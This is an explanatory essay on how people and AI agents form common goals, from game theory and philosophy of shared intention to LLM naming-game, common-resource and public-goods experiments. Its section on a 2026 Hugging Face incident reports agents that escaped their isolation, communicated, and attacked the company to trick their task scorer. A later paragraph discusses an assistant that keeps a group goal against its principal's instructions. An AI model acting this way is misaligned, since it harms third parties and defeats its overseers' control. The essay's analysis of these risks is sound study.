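In the prisoner's dilemma, two people would both gain by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, suggest thinking of two people who fish the same waters. Each can overfish or hold back so that the fish stock recovers.

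| | Ben holds back | Ben overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben holds back, Ana gets 5 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If he overfishes, she gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by holding back. She does better by overfishing either way, and the same is true for him, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

Repetition can change this. Suppose they fish every season, with no known last season, and each holds back until the other overfishes, then overfishes for ever. Let γ be the discount factor, as in the assistance game. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − γ). Overfishing now brings 5 this season and 1 in every later season. Ana therefore has no reason to cheat if

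3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2. With γ = 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and cheating 14. With γ = 0.4, holding back is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the threat is too weak.

Ana and Ben are each still maximising only their own catch, though an observer might conclude that they have adopted the common goal of conserving the fish. Ana would overfish in any season when she was sure Ben would never find out. At most, a healthy stock is a shared means to their separate goals. Permanent overfishing by both would also be stable, since neither could gain by holding back alone.

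Threats don't explain all the cooperation that researchers observe. According to Gold and Sugden, typically 40 to 50% of people cooperate when they play the game for money, anonymously and only once, even though nobody can retaliate.

### The stag hunt

Another game comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together. If Ana and Ben both hunt the stag, each gets 4. Anyone who hunts it alone gets 0. Either can instead catch a hare, which is worth 3 whatever the other does.

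| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Ana isn't tempted to betray Ben here, because the stag is the best outcome for both of them, but she may doubt that he will hunt it. If p is the probability that he does, hunting the stag is worth 4p to her and hunting hares is worth 3, so she should hunt the stag only if p is above 3/4. Even if she is 70% sure of him, the stag is worth only 2.8, so she should hunt hares. If each expects the other to hunt hares, both will do so and confirm the expectation.

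Talking helps more in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ben plans to hunt a hare, he gains nothing by persuading Ana to hunt the stag, so she has little reason to doubt his promise to join her. But if he plans to overfish, he gains 4 by persuading her to hold back, so she has much more reason to doubt his promise.

Catching the stag can be a common goal, but again it may be a shared means to separate ends. Each hunter may want only their own share of the meat, in which case both would lose interest in the stag if hares became worth 5.

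### Why a common goal may not be enough

Ana and Ben's interests agree completely in a game called Hi-Lo. Each chooses High or Low without knowing the other's choice. If both choose High they get 2 each, if both choose Low they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing.

| | Ben chooses High | Ben chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

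Almost everyone thinks the answer is obviously High. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which 56 students played two such games. High paid ten times as much as Low in one game and only a ninth more in the other, and 54 of the students chose High each time.

Explaining why is surprisingly hard. Ana should choose High if she thinks the probability that Ben will choose it is above 1/3. But a rational Ben will choose it only if he expects her to, and what he expects depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. Both choosing Low is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice alone. Standard game theory gives Ana no way to get from "we would both do better with High" to "I should choose High".

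*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. Giving two machines the same non-indexical goal prevents conflict, but they could still miscoordinate.

### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places and times would work just as well if both people chose them. People choose noon because it stands out and they expect it to stand out to others. Schelling called such a solution a *focal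 point*.

High stands out in Hi-Lo because it has the higher payoff, so focal points can explain why people expect each other to choose it. But they show that choosing it is rational only if Ana already has reason to think Ben will act on what stands out. People can also use focal points without sharing a goal. Schelling applied the idea to bargaining, where two rivals who each want everything may settle on an equal split because any other division would invite further argument.

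Focal points can also come from past practice. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) describes a town where the telephone company cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, the lines would be busy, and if neither did, both would be left waiting. The residents solved this by having the original caller ring back, and they kept doing so because everyone expected it.

On Lewis's account, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms, expects others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as others do. The situation must be a coordination problem, and all this must be common knowledge. Something is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

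A convention needs no meeting or promise, so it explains well how strangers coordinate. But it usually gives them a shared means to separate goals. The two callers both want the line restored, but one may want to sell insurance and the other to turn him down. A convention can also preserve a bad choice as easily as a good one, because if everyone in a town has always chosen Low, each person has a strong reason to choose Low tomorrow.

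### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach and the philosopher Natalie Gold have developed a different answer to Hi-Lo. They propose that Ana can ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". The best combination for the two of them is for both to choose High, so her part is to choose High. She doesn't need to predict Ben's choice and find her best reply to it.

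Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning for a group S as follows, where U is a function that scores outcomes for the group:

1. I belong to S.
2. Everyone in S identifies with the group, and this is common knowledge among them.
3. Everyone in S wants U to be as high as possible, which is also common knowledge.
4. One combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other, and the members have common knowledge of this too.
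5. Therefore, I should do my part of A.

Identifying with a group, in this sense, means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective. If the group has only one member, team reasoning becomes ordinary individual reasoning. Gold and Sugden therefore see no reason to accept individual reasoning as valid but reject team reasoning, unless the idea of a group acting as an agent is incoherent.

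The same argument supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If U is the average payoff, it is 3 when both fishers hold back, 2.5 when only one does and 1 when neither does. But this conclusion depends on U. If mutual restraint gave each fisher 2 instead of 3, the average would be highest when only one held back. Premise 4 would then fail, because U would be the same whichever fisher held back. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) similarly finds that team reasoning can justify either of two lopsided outcomes in one of its games.

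Premise 2 is demanding as well, since Ana often can't be sure that Ben is thinking as a team member. Bacharach compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices that 3 each is better than 1 each may see a problem "for us", while one who notices that the other player could take 5 and leave her with 0 may see a problem "for me". In his theory people don't choose how they see the game, which would explain why experimenters find both cooperation and defection.

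He therefore gave each player a probability ω of seeing the problem as one for the team. A team-minded player looks for the rule that gives the highest expected U, knowing that only other team-minded players will follow it. In the fishing game, the rule is to hold back however small ω is, because the average payoff is higher when one person holds back than when nobody does. Ana may then hold back even if she is almost certain that Ben will exploit her.

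The stag hunt comes out differently. Suppose that players who don't think as a team hunt hares. If team-minded players hunt the stag, the expected average payoff is

4ω² + 3ω(1 − ω) + 3(1 − ω)² = 3 + ω(4ω − 3)

Hunting hares gives 3 for certain, so hunting the stag is better only if ω is above 3/4, the same confidence Ana needed as an individual. Team reasoning solves Hi-Lo, but it doesn't remove the hunters' need to trust each other.

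Sugden's own version protects Ana from exploitation by requiring assurance. She does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, compare this to a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. Experience can provide this assurance. If people in a town generally give directions to strangers, each resident has evidence that the others will do their part.

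The two versions also involve different goals. In Bacharach's version, team members want U to be as high as possible, so they have a common goal, at least while they see the situation as "ours". In Sugden's, a member accepts U as the group's objective and is ready to do her part, but may not want to promote it if the others don't. Neither version explains how the group came to have U, so team reasoning is better at explaining how a common goal leads to action than where the goal comes from.

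### Would altered payoffs or beliefs do the same work?

Many game theorists consider team reasoning unnecessary. Ken Binmore argues that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is rational only under "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If Ana's payoffs describe everything she wants, she must prefer to overfish whatever Ben does. If she holds back, she must care about something else, such as fairness or Ben's welfare, and the theorist should change her payoffs to include it.

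This works for the fishing game. Suppose Ana and Ben each want the average payoff to be as high as possible, but still reason as individuals. If Ben holds back, the average is 3 if Ana holds back and 2.5 if she overfishes. If Ben overfishes, the average is 2.5 if she holds back and 1 if she overfishes. Holding back is better for Ana's goal either way, so she doesn't need to ask what "we" should do.

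Gold and Sugden reply with a prisoner's dilemma in which changing the payoffs isn't enough. Each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. The average payoffs are 8, 6 and 5. If both players want the highest average, each should cooperate if the other does and defect if the other does. This new game is a form of Hi-Lo, which individual reasoning cannot solve.

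In the original Hi-Lo, new payoffs don't help. Ana and Ben always receive equal amounts, so a dislike of inequality changes nothing. If each valued the other's payoff as much as their own, High would be worth 4 and Low 2, and they would face the same problem with larger numbers. A wish to repay kindness doesn't help either, because when both choose Low, each is doing the most they can for the other, given the other's choice.

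A critic can instead explain the choice of High by the players' beliefs. If Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to choose either option, her expected payoff is 1 from High and 0.5 from Low, so she will choose High. If Ben thinks she reasons this way, he will choose it too. Gold and Sugden accept that people could reach High like this, but they find it unsatisfactory to assume imperfect rationality to explain such a simple choice. Ana treats Ben as if he chose at random, although he is as capable of thinking about the game as she is.

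Their reply is persuasive about why High is the reasonable choice, but it doesn't show that the 54 students reasoned as a team. Students who expected their partners to choose at random would also have chosen High. Gold and Sugden accept that individual and team reasoning can produce identical behaviour. People's choices in Hi-Lo are therefore poor evidence of whether they think as "I" or as "we".

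### Shared intention and joint commitment

Some philosophers have approached the question through intentions. If Ana and Ben each plan to go to Edinburgh and happen to meet on the train, both intend to go, but they don't intend to go together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls accounts "summative" if they treat a group's attitude as the sum of its members' attitudes. A simple summative account misses the difference between two people who each intend to go and two people who intend to go together.

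Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of individual intentions that refer to one another. For Ana and Ben to share an intention to paint a house, he requires roughly, in *Shared Intention* (1993), that each intends that they paint it, that each intends this to happen partly because of the other's intention, and that their detailed plans fit together. All of this must be common knowledge. If Ana plans to paint the whole house red and Ben plans to paint it all blue, they must be willing to revise their plans until they fit. Ana also can't meet these conditions by forcing Ben to hold a brush, because she has to intend that his own intention plays a part.

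Gold and Sugden object that the basic conditions may be too broad. Suppose Ana and Ben want the same resource. If they share it, each gets 2. If one grabs it and the other backs down, the one who grabs gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they fight, both lose 5. Suppose also that both know that, in their positions, Ana always grabs and Ben always backs down. Each then intends an action that fits the other's intention, and both know this. But their behaviour is merely coordinated, like that of the swimmers, and nobody would say they are acting together.

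Bratman's *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) adds conditions that rule this out. The participants must respond to each other as they go, as singers do in a duet, and each must be willing, in at least some circumstances, to help the other with an unexpected problem. Ben would be unlikely to help Ana grab. Gold and Sugden find the idea clear enough but object that Bratman does not analyse mutual responsiveness. They suggest that the two theories complement each other, with Bratman describing a readiness to act as a group and team reasoning describing how the members then choose their actions.

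Bratman's painters can have different reasons for painting the house. Ana may want a new colour, and Ben may want to get rid of the mildew. A painted house is then their common goal, but each wants it as a means to a different end. If Ben discovers a spray that removes mildew, he may lose interest in painting.

Bratman and Margaret Gilbert disagree about what Ben owes Ana at that point. In *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work, Gilbert argues that people who act together are parties to a *joint commitment*. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and once both have done so, neither can cancel the commitment alone. If Ana and Ben are walking together and he walks off without a word, she is entitled to rebuke him. On Gilbert's view, this entitlement is part of what it means to walk together and doesn't depend on a separate moral rule about keeping promises.

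Bratman thinks that people who share an intention usually have obligations to each other, because they have usually made promises or encouraged each other to rely on them, but that these obligations aren't part of the shared intention itself. Two singers could agree that either may stop at any moment for any reason, and it would still seem natural to say that they intend to sing a duet. This is a good reason to doubt that every shared intention carries an obligation. Gilbert's account is more convincing in cases where people feel wronged by a partner who leaves without explanation, even if nobody promised anything.

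The accounts also differ on whether participants must have a common goal. Bratman requires each person to intend the joint activity, so the participants have at least a common instrumental goal. Gilbert allows a joint commitment to continue after the participants have privately stopped wanting what they committed to. Ana and Ben might both keep walking, each wishing the other would suggest going home. They would still be jointly committed, but they would no longer have a common goal in the sense of a goal that each of them holds.

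### Joint goals for machines

In the 1990s, computer scientists needed definitions precise enough to guide the design of machines that work in teams. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue that drivers in ordinary traffic are not a team, even if road signs coordinate them perfectly. Drivers who decide to travel as a convoy behave more like a single agent.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows how a convoy can fail if it rests only on individual intentions. Suppose Ana agrees to drive ahead of Ben until he knows his way home. Both intend to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If Ana realises that she has forgotten where he lives, she has to give up leading him, and nothing in the agreement stops her from speeding away. If Ben recognises a street, he can pull over to enjoy the view without telling her. Or Ben may pull over with engine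 trouble, and Ana may wrongly conclude that he knows the way.

To prevent this, Levesque and colleagues define a *joint persistent goal*. In the definition, p is what the team wants to achieve and q is the reason for wanting it. *Mutual belief* works like common knowledge, except that the belief need not be true. Ana and Ben have a joint persistent goal to achieve p if:

1. They mutually believe that p is not true now.
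2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each has p as a *weak goal*.

Ana has p as a weak goal if she doesn't believe p is true yet and still wants to achieve it. She also has p as a weak goal if she believes p is already true or impossible, and wants to make this mutually believed. The version of the definition in lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone adds the case where p has become irrelevant.

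The definition uses a weak goal because team members can learn things at different times. Levesque and colleagues first tried requiring both members to keep wanting p until they mutually believed that it was achieved or impossible. But if Ben privately learns that p is impossible, he has to stop wanting it at once, before he can tell Ana. Under the final definition, he gives up p but acquires a new persistent goal of letting her know, so when he recognises his street, he has to signal before he turns off. Levesque and colleagues prove from the definition that he acquires this goal whether he learns that p is impossible or that it has been achieved.

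They also prove that each member of the team is individually committed to p. Ana can't give up just because she suspects that Ben has, since she can rely on him to tell her if she is wasting her time, and a team whose members quit at the first doubt would break up. The definition also predicts much of what people say when they work together. For example, "ready" and "uh-huh" maintain the mutual belief that the joint action is under way.

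This duty to inform resembles an obligation between Gilbert's walkers, but Levesque and colleagues treat it as a goal each member has, without supposing that either has a right to complain. It also depends on the strong assumptions that communication always succeeds eventually and that an agent who decides a goal is impossible never changes its mind. A single suspicion can prevent a joint persistent goal from existing. If Ana believes that Ben thinks she distrusts him, they lack the required mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues apply this point to treaties between suspicious countries, and admit that their theory doesn't explain how to build trust.

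A joint persistent goal determines when team members should speak, but not which combination of actions they should choose. *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (2021) proposes that software agents use team reasoning to make this choice. If a combination of actions is best for the team, each agent should expect the others to do their parts.

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, deal with larger tasks that a team has to plan and divide. Their example is Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner together. She will make the appetiser, he will make lasagne, and they will make dessert together. To have a *SharedPlan*, as Grosz and Kraus call it, the two need:

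- mutual belief in a recipe for the whole task, meaning a way of doing it, though the recipe may be incomplete
- individual intentions that the dinner be made, and that the other person succeed with their part
- individual plans for the appetiser and the lasagne, and a joint plan for the dessert.

Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagne, but she does need to know whether he wants the only large pan at the same time she does. Because she intends that he succeed, she has a reason to choose another pan or another time. An earlier version of the theory, by Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, did not adequately provide for this commitment to a partner's success. Grosz and Kraus claim that the revised version has the features Bratman requires of shared cooperative activity. They intend it as a specification for designers, not a program to run directly, and researchers have used it to design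 a dialogue system.

Plans can also start out incomplete. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, and the two of them may start cooking before settling on a dessert. They fill in the missing parts as they talk and work.

SharedPlans also allow a team to contract work out. If Kate and Dan are renovating their house, they might hire someone to redo the floors. All three then aim for finished floors, but the floor-layer may do so only because the couple will pay him. He can do the job perfectly without caring whether they finish the kitchen, whereas Kate and Dan must each intend that the other succeed.

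## Do AI agents form common goals with one another?

A designer who uses joint persistent goals or SharedPlans writes each machine's commitments into it. Most current AI agents instead get their behaviour from training and written instructions, so researchers have to test whether a group of them has a common goal.

Coordinated behaviour doesn't show whether AI agents have a common goal. Ana and Ben both wanted their car to run, but Ana might have stopped caring once she worked from home. A similar change in circumstances can be used to test AI agents. If an agent keeps working towards the group's goal when its own payoff or instructions no longer favour this, it probably has that goal itself. If it stops, the group's goal was at most a means to its own goals.

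### One reward for the whole team

Developers can build in a common goal by giving every agent the same reward. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. They try to complete five stacks, one for each colour, for a team score of up to 25. The same outcomes satisfy every agent, so they only have to learn to coordinate.

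AI agents usually learn by *self-play*, which means practising with copies of themselves or with the same training partners. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), agents trained this way can play Hanabi better than people do, but they easily pick up private conventions. For example, the hint "blue" may come to mean "play your first card from the left", but an unfamiliar partner will take it as information about blue cards. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls such conventions arbitrary handshakes, which fail with people and even with agents trained separately with the same algorithm.

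A simpler game shows why. Suppose two agents each press one of five buttons and score only if they press the same one. Matching on any of the four red buttons, which differ only in position, earns 10 points, and matching on the green button earns 9. One pair that trains together may settle on the second red button and always score 10, while another pair may settle on the fourth. If agents from different pairs meet, and each is equally likely to have learned any of the red buttons, they match a quarter of the time and average 2.5 points. They would have scored 9 if both had pressed green, but nothing in their training rewarded them for choosing what a stranger would choose.

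*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) changes self-play to correct this. During training, the algorithm randomly relabels interchangeable features of the game, such as the red buttons or the colours in Hanabi. Agents that habitually press the second red button then earn only 2.5 on average, so they learn to press green. In Hanabi, the method produced agents that could play with unfamiliar AIs and with people. But someone must specify in advance which features are interchangeable, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) still describes playing Hanabi with unfamiliar partners as a challenge.

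AI agents that play Hanabi have a common goal because their developers gave them one. The game can't show whether they would keep pursuing that goal if they could gain more by abandoning it, since every player receives the same score.

### Agreeing on a name

Experiments are more informative when the agents start with separate scores. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten that was reshuffled each time. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and results of its last five interactions.

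All four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, reached agreement across the whole population. Three of the four did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

No agent had the population's agreement as an instruction. The prompt told each one to maximise its own points and did not mention that it belonged to a population. If p is the probability that the next partner picks a certain letter, picking it is worth

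100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

so a purely selfish agent should pick whichever letter it expects to be most common. As more agents do this, the most common letter becomes more common still. The result even falls short of a convention in David Lewis's strict sense, because agents that don't know about the population can't have common knowledge of how it behaves. Ashery and colleagues also report that some agents treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss in order to harm the partner's score, which is hardly a sign of a common goal.

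The populations favored one letter over the other even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M available, copies of Llama 3.1 first picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Their memories of earlier rounds then tilted their choices toward M. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q picked M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M picked Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated until most runs ended in agreement on M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and testing one agent's first choice would not reveal it.

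They then tried to overturn an established letter by adding agents that always used the other one. In a Llama 3 population, one such agent in 48, or about 2%, was enough to overturn the weaker letter. In a Llama 2 population, overturning the stronger letter took 67%. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. The agents kept their letter only while it helped them match, and switched when enough of their partners used the other one.

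In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the work to eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger populations. Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one where none existed, or reverse it. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, a population that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

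Rewards seem to matter for agreement in large groups. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size, which varied by model. Ashery and colleagues note that those agents had no incentive to agree. Their own experiment differed in other ways too, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that agents seek group agreement for its own sake.

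### Are the agents reacting to each other at all?

Critics of the naming experiments argued that the models might be reproducing similar experiments from their training data. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, investigated this with twelve small models that anyone can download and run. Ten of them formed naming conventions, six by the fiftieth interaction, which was the earliest his rule could detect one. For the five of those six with a full record, all of the first twenty interactions were matches, always on the first name in the list.

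He had shown every agent the same list in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, so their earlier speed had depended partly on the shared order. They still settled on the same name as before, and much faster than a standard mathematical model of the game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. Copies of one model tend to favour the same name, much as Schelling's strangers in New York all thought of noon, so they can choose the same name with little influence on one another and without any common goal.

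Bin Tareaf also found that copies of a small Llama 3.1 model never formed a convention in the ordinary game, but always did when their instructions described them as self-interested. If conventions depended on concern for the group, those instructions should have made conventions rarer.

He also reports that conventions still formed when the game rewarded players for choosing different names. Habit explains this better than loyalty to the group, because agents that keep matching when it loses both players points serve neither themselves nor the group. A useful test of loyalty has to change what is good for one agent without changing what is good for the group.

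### Sharing a resource

In the naming game, an agent that helps its partner also helps itself. When agents share a resource, their interests can conflict. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents repeatedly take from a common resource and can talk to each other. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the set-up as five copies of one model that have to balance their own consumption against preserving the resource.

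Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 12, the lake refills to 80 tonnes, then to 40, and they empty it in the third month. Each agent gets 32 tonnes in all, compared with 120 tonnes in a year of taking 10 a month.

In 2024, only the largest and most powerful models kept the resource going at least some of the time, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to success. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure describes only early results.

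Success or failure in GovSim is weak evidence about agents' goals. An agent that cares only about its own catch has good reason to take 10 tonnes if it expects the others to do the same. Agents that all want to preserve the lake's fish can still wipe them out if they don't foresee the effect of taking 12 tonnes each. The reproducibility study suggests that poor foresight may be part of the problem, and describes a prompt that tells agents how much everyone can take before the resource shrinks. This information would help both selfish and public-spirited agents.

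*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which also builds on GovSim, cites studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation in such groups. All three could improve cooperation by changing what each agent gains from it, without giving the agents a common goal.

### Reasoning models and public goods

A public goods game makes the conflict sharper, because an agent always earns more in the current round by contributing less. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. An agent that contributes c tokens therefore gets

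(20 − c) + 1.6C/N

where C is the total contribution and N is the number of agents in the group. If all seven are in one group, every token contributed brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. Members of the first group received another 20 tokens to use for rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. If nobody in this group spent tokens on sanctions, each member ended the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

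The prompt did not tell the agents what to aim for. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Type | Mean contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
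| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 on average. They mostly used punishment to enforce cooperation, whereas the models preferred rewards.

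*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that o1, a reasoning model, cooperated less than GPT-4o and was less likely to punish those who broke the group's norms. In mixed groups of four, reasoning models lowered the whole group's contributions over repeated rounds.

It is less clear that reasoning was the cause. The models also differed in other aspects of their training, and within o3-mini, more reasoning effort went with higher average contributions, though the figures for high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview each come from a single run. Bin Tareaf's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect because he changed only the instructions to one model. When he asked Qwen3-8B to reason step by step in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points. However, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered another model's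 rate by 58 points. Behaviour that changes this easily is poor evidence of a settled goal.

Ordinary models' high contributions look more like loyalty to a group, since these agents gave up tokens they could have kept, but an agent could be just as generous because it miscalculated its own interest. Llama's stated reason for one contribution was to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Contributing actually lowers the agent's own payoff unless other agents reward it enough to make up the loss. By contrast, o1-mini's reasoning was that without sanctions it would earn most by contributing nothing, which is correct for a single round.

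Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's parameters and told it as a story for two of the models. Llama kept cooperating and o1-mini kept defecting. This suggests that Llama's cooperation did not depend on one exact set of payoffs. It is the best evidence in these games for something like a common goal, though it doesn't rule out a fixed habit of contributing.

Changing the instructions had a much greater effect in Bin Tareaf's experiment. Two models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, cooperated in every round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. When he described the agents as self-interested, they stopped cooperating entirely. The description may have given them a new goal instead of tempting them away from an old one. If so, any goal they had before also came from the prompt, and they had not formed it by dealing with one another.

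All these results come from models that are now old or small. Cooperation in the ordinary version of Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0 to 100% across twelve models, so it would be rash to predict how current systems behave from any of these results.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents cooperated on a large scale during a test of their ability to find and exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seemed mainly to want to understand the program that scored their tasks so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. Each agent had its own task, so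 the attack was largely a shared means for each to succeed separately. But some agents risked failing their own task to help the others, as we would expect if they had a common goal. Those agents often had little left to lose, however, which weakens this evidence.

### Who counts as "we"?

Common goals among AI agents can be very useful to people. Robots that share the goal of keeping a warehouse in order won't compete for the same shelf. Flint and colleagues cite research in which pairs of models answered more accurately after debating and small groups achieved more by dividing up the work. If several people's assistants manage a shared resource, those people will be better off if the assistants behave like Llama in the public goods game than if they behave like o1-mini.

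Whether cooperation is good for people depends on whom it harms, and the payoffs in these games leave out everyone who isn't playing. In the fishing game, Ana and Ben get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if neither does. The payoffs could be the same if they owned competing shops, AI agents set their prices, and "holding back" meant keeping prices high. An agent that reasons as a team member would then keep prices high. The two shops together would gain 4 compared with open competition, but their customers would pay higher prices. An agent that undercut its rival would look uncooperative in the experiments, but here it would help the public.

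The agents' common goal would protect customers if it included their interests, but somebody has to add those interests. Agents can disregard people's interests without being hostile to them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, and they kept trying even though this went against Hugging Face's interests.

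The naming experiments show another risk, which doesn't depend on any common goal. A population can settle on a biased convention that no agent prefers at the start, or one agent in 48 can switch the population to a new convention. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups as well as in single agents. This seems right, since testing each agent alone could miss both problems.

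A strong common goal also carries a risk that a weak one doesn't. Suppose Alice's assistant belongs to a group of assistants that share information to get their users better prices, and she tells it to stop sharing hers. If the assistant pursues the group's goal only to serve Alice, it will stop. If it keeps pursuing that goal even when its instructions change, it passes the test for a common goal, but Alice has lost control of it. People would want an agent to refuse an outsider's bribe to betray the group, but to leave the group when its principal legitimately tells it to. For most purposes, then, a common goal that each agent holds only on its principal's behalf is safer than one it would pursue regardless of its principal's instructions.

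## Can a machine hold short-term and long-term goals at once?

An assistant that pursues goals on Alice's behalf takes on the conflicts between them. At eleven at night she wants to watch one more video, but for months she has wanted more sleep. The assistant would play the video every night if it served only her immediate wants, and would refuse to play it even on her birthday if it served only her lasting ones.

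To serve a person well, an AI has to judge which of her wants should take priority on a given night. It also has to be able to work towards a goal months away while dealing with what she needs now.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies often rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to reply to a post, share it or linger on it. This ranking serves what Gabriel calls revealed preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied whether it also gives people what they say they want.

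In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, they took the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, mixed together in random order. The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers about the most recent tweets varied.

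| What participants reported | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Their opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

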